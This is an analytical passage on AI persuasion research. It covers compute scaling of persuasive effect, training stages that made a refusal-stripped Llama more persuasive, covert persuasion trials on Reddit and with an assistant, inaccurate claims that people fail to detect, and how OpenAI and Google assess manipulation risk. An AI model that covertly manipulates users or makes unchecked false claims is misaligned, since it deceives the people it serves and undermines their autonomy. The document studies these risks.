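Returns to computing power still diminish, since each further gain of 1.59 points requires ten times as much computing power as the one before. For a model that moves people by 10 points, a hundredfold increase would raise the effect to about 13. Doubling the effect to 20 would take roughly two million times as much computing power, if the trend continued that far. In the hypothetical forecast, going from 10 to 13 would multiply the population effect by 1.3, which is small compared with the factor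 of 160 that the forecast's range already spans.

The trend disappeared among models that AI companies had trained for release with their own methods. Their estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 9.1 for Grok 3, which by outside estimates had used about 12 times as much computing power. How a company finishes training its model can matter more than size, and a forecaster can't predict the effect of that training from computing budgets.

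Experiments have produced conflicting results about which kind of extra training makes a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a small Llama model that had been modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse requests. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, which stopped its remaining refusals, then on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. Each text was neutral, written by GPT-4, or written by the model at one of these stages.

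Training on persuasive examples increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. The final stage added 0.03, which was not significant. By contrast, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no significant gain from imitating persuasive conversations but a clear gain from a program that picked the most promising reply.

The different starting points could explain this. A model just trained on conspiracy websites has a lot to learn from good arguments, while the models in the larger study could already argue competently. Dalmiere and colleagues also had only about 167 people per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed a useful gain from the final stage. Their finding that GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones is hard to reconcile with much larger experiments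 in which GPT-4 moved opinion by several points.

Newer models seem to be more persuasive, but the best comparison between generations is indirect. Chen, Kalla and Le chose the chatbots' sides differently in their August and November 2025 experiments, so the raw results aren't comparable. However, both experiments included Grok 4, which can serve as a baseline. The table shows each model's average lead over Grok 4 across the two issues, in percentage points of people persuaded.

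| Developer | August model's lead | November model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 1.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 3.1 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −0.4 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |

All three leads grew, by about 1 to 4 points. Each could be off by a point or two through chance alone, and Grok 4 may have been at a particular disadvantage in the second experiment. Together, they suggest steady improvement rather than a sudden jump.

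AI persuaders may have little room left to improve by making more factual claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Their AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes around eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Since a better model can't make people read faster, it would have to choose better claims or keep people talking for longer.

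### What better models could change

Reach therefore has more room to grow than the effect per exposure. More capable AI could extend reach in a way that advertising can't, by making assistants useful enough that people consult them every day. Agents that summarise the news or choose what to buy could also shape what people see and do without arguing with them, and experiments that test arguments don't measure this influence.

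Daily use of an assistant could also make persuasion last longer, because the assistant can repeat or update an argument before its effect fades. Lower running costs would mainly help campaigns that replace paid canvassers.

Forecasters have good reasons to expect population effects to stay small anyway. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve even when AI use is widespread. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people evolved to be wary of anyone who might mislead them, so no technology should make them easy to manipulate. Field trials of campaign contact fit this view.

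But participants in the contest between AI and expert humans were poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Wariness of strangers may protect people more against a leaflet than against a fluent persuader who supplies dozens of facts they have no time to check.

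The best argument against relying on history is that past campaigns had very little time with each voter. Canvassers spend minutes at a door, and an advertisement lasts seconds. Friends and partners have years together, but researchers know much less about how far such people shift each other's politics. An assistant that helps someone with work, health and money could earn similar trust. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant counts against the idea that this happens quickly or without the user noticing, but eight weeks is short, and the assistant rarely raised the subject it was meant to persuade users about.

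A forecaster can combine these views by weighting each one by its probability. Suppose they give a 90% chance to a future like the worked example, with an average effect of 0.03 scale points. They give the remaining 10% to a future in which 30% of adults regularly discuss politics with an assistant that favours one side, and each of those adults ends up 2.5 points from where they would otherwise have been. The average effect across the population in that future is 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75 points. The overall average is then 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.10 points, and about three quarters of it comes from the less likely future.

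The forecast then depends mostly on that 10%. Evidence that people regularly ask assistants for political advice, and keep using ones that take sides, should raise it. Evidence that users leave partisan assistants, or that assistants with opposite leanings split the market and their effects cancel out, should lower it. Another survey experiment with a ten-minute chat would hardly change it.

### How earlier forecasts have done

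In late 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described what persuasive AI might look like after five and ten years if things went badly. The five-year date has now arrived. In that scenario, people found it very hard to tell bots from ordinary internet users. The Zurich team's covert trial on Reddit fits this, since no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, but the trial covered only one forum. Barnes also imagined authoritarian states spending billions of dollars on AI propaganda. The operations that companies have caught look much smaller, though there is no way to count the ones they missed.

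Barnes's ten-year scenario included really good personal assistants that people trusted more than their friends on some technical questions. Widespread use came sooner than that. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, but the number of users doesn't show whether they trust a chatbot more than a friend.

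For the forecast's most demanding test, Barnes defined "highly competent persuasion" as an AI's ability to talk to someone who has been warned that it might lie and have about a 50% chance of becoming that person's most trusted source of information for the next few days. The main persuasion experiments measure opinions on an assigned issue, so this test remains open even when a chatbot beats champion debaters.

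One reader replied with a more ordinary scenario, in which AI tools had doubled the effect of propaganda and similar content by 2026. Experiments don't support a doubling for written messages, where AI and human persuaders have been about equally effective on average. On college tuition, newer chatbots persuaded about 1.5 times as many people as a short video did. But the scenario also included better recommendation systems and cheaper censorship, which these experiments didn't test.

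Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In text conversations with strangers, AI has since beaten every group of skilled people that researchers have matched against it, so he was right about persuasion at least in that setting. His claim that it would come "well before" general intelligence looks weaker, because Chen, Kalla and Le were already describing the models of late 2025 as increasingly superhuman in mathematics and coding, so persuasion was not far ahead of every other skill. Altman also expected "some very strange outcomes", which is too vague to score.

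The 19-model study also forecast that ten times more computing power would add only about 1.6 points. The newer models in the contest with debaters moved people by about 13 to 14 points, less than the 15.9 points Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had estimated for their best combination of model, training and instructions. This is a rough check because the issues and questions differed, but it shows no sign of a sudden jump.

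Predictions about what models can do in a conversation have held up better than predictions about their effects on society, including the warnings of disaster in the 2024 elections. This is partly because experiments can settle predictions about conversations within months. Forecasters who want to learn from their mistakes should also attach a number, a date and a method of measurement to their predictions about society.

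### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

Companies also make forecasts when they decide which dangers to test for before releasing a model. OpenAI and Google have reached different conclusions about persuasion.

OpenAI listed persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. It rated each on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. For persuasion, OpenAI instead relies on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

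The evidence fits some of these criteria better than others. Researchers can measure the effect per exposure well, but not a population effect of a few hundredths of a point. Opinions change gradually rather than instantaneously, but if those changes decided an election, the result would be very hard to reverse, so the last criterion doesn't clearly rule persuasion out.

At the time, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's view that many of these problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and called the argument for excluding persuasion "entirely unpersuasive" (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators rather than as a core risk.

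OpenAI's policy may change again. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about complying with Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August, though for cybersecurity reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 version.

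Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, over the course of its interactions with people, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

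If a model reached this threshold, Google would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable in a written safety case before releasing it. The assessment can consider how widely Google plans to release the model and whether rivals already offer something similar. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model because, it argues, manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

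Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests AI models for manipulation with human participants. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model told to steer them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and also measure behaviour, which is an advantage over most persuasion experiments. The tests cover both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it).

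Google's threshold has no number, so outsiders can't tell whether a 13-point shift in a survey experiment would be close to it. A test of this kind also measures effect per exposure, the factor that contributed least to the uncertainty in the worked example. OpenAI's limits on campaigning and its investigations target reach instead, but they don't require the company to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

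Both companies concentrate on misuse by outsiders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all use the same few models, power could shift to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. Google currently considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and restricted access, enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Those controls can stop a rogue employee from biasing an assistant's answers, but they can't stop a company's leaders from deciding to bias them.
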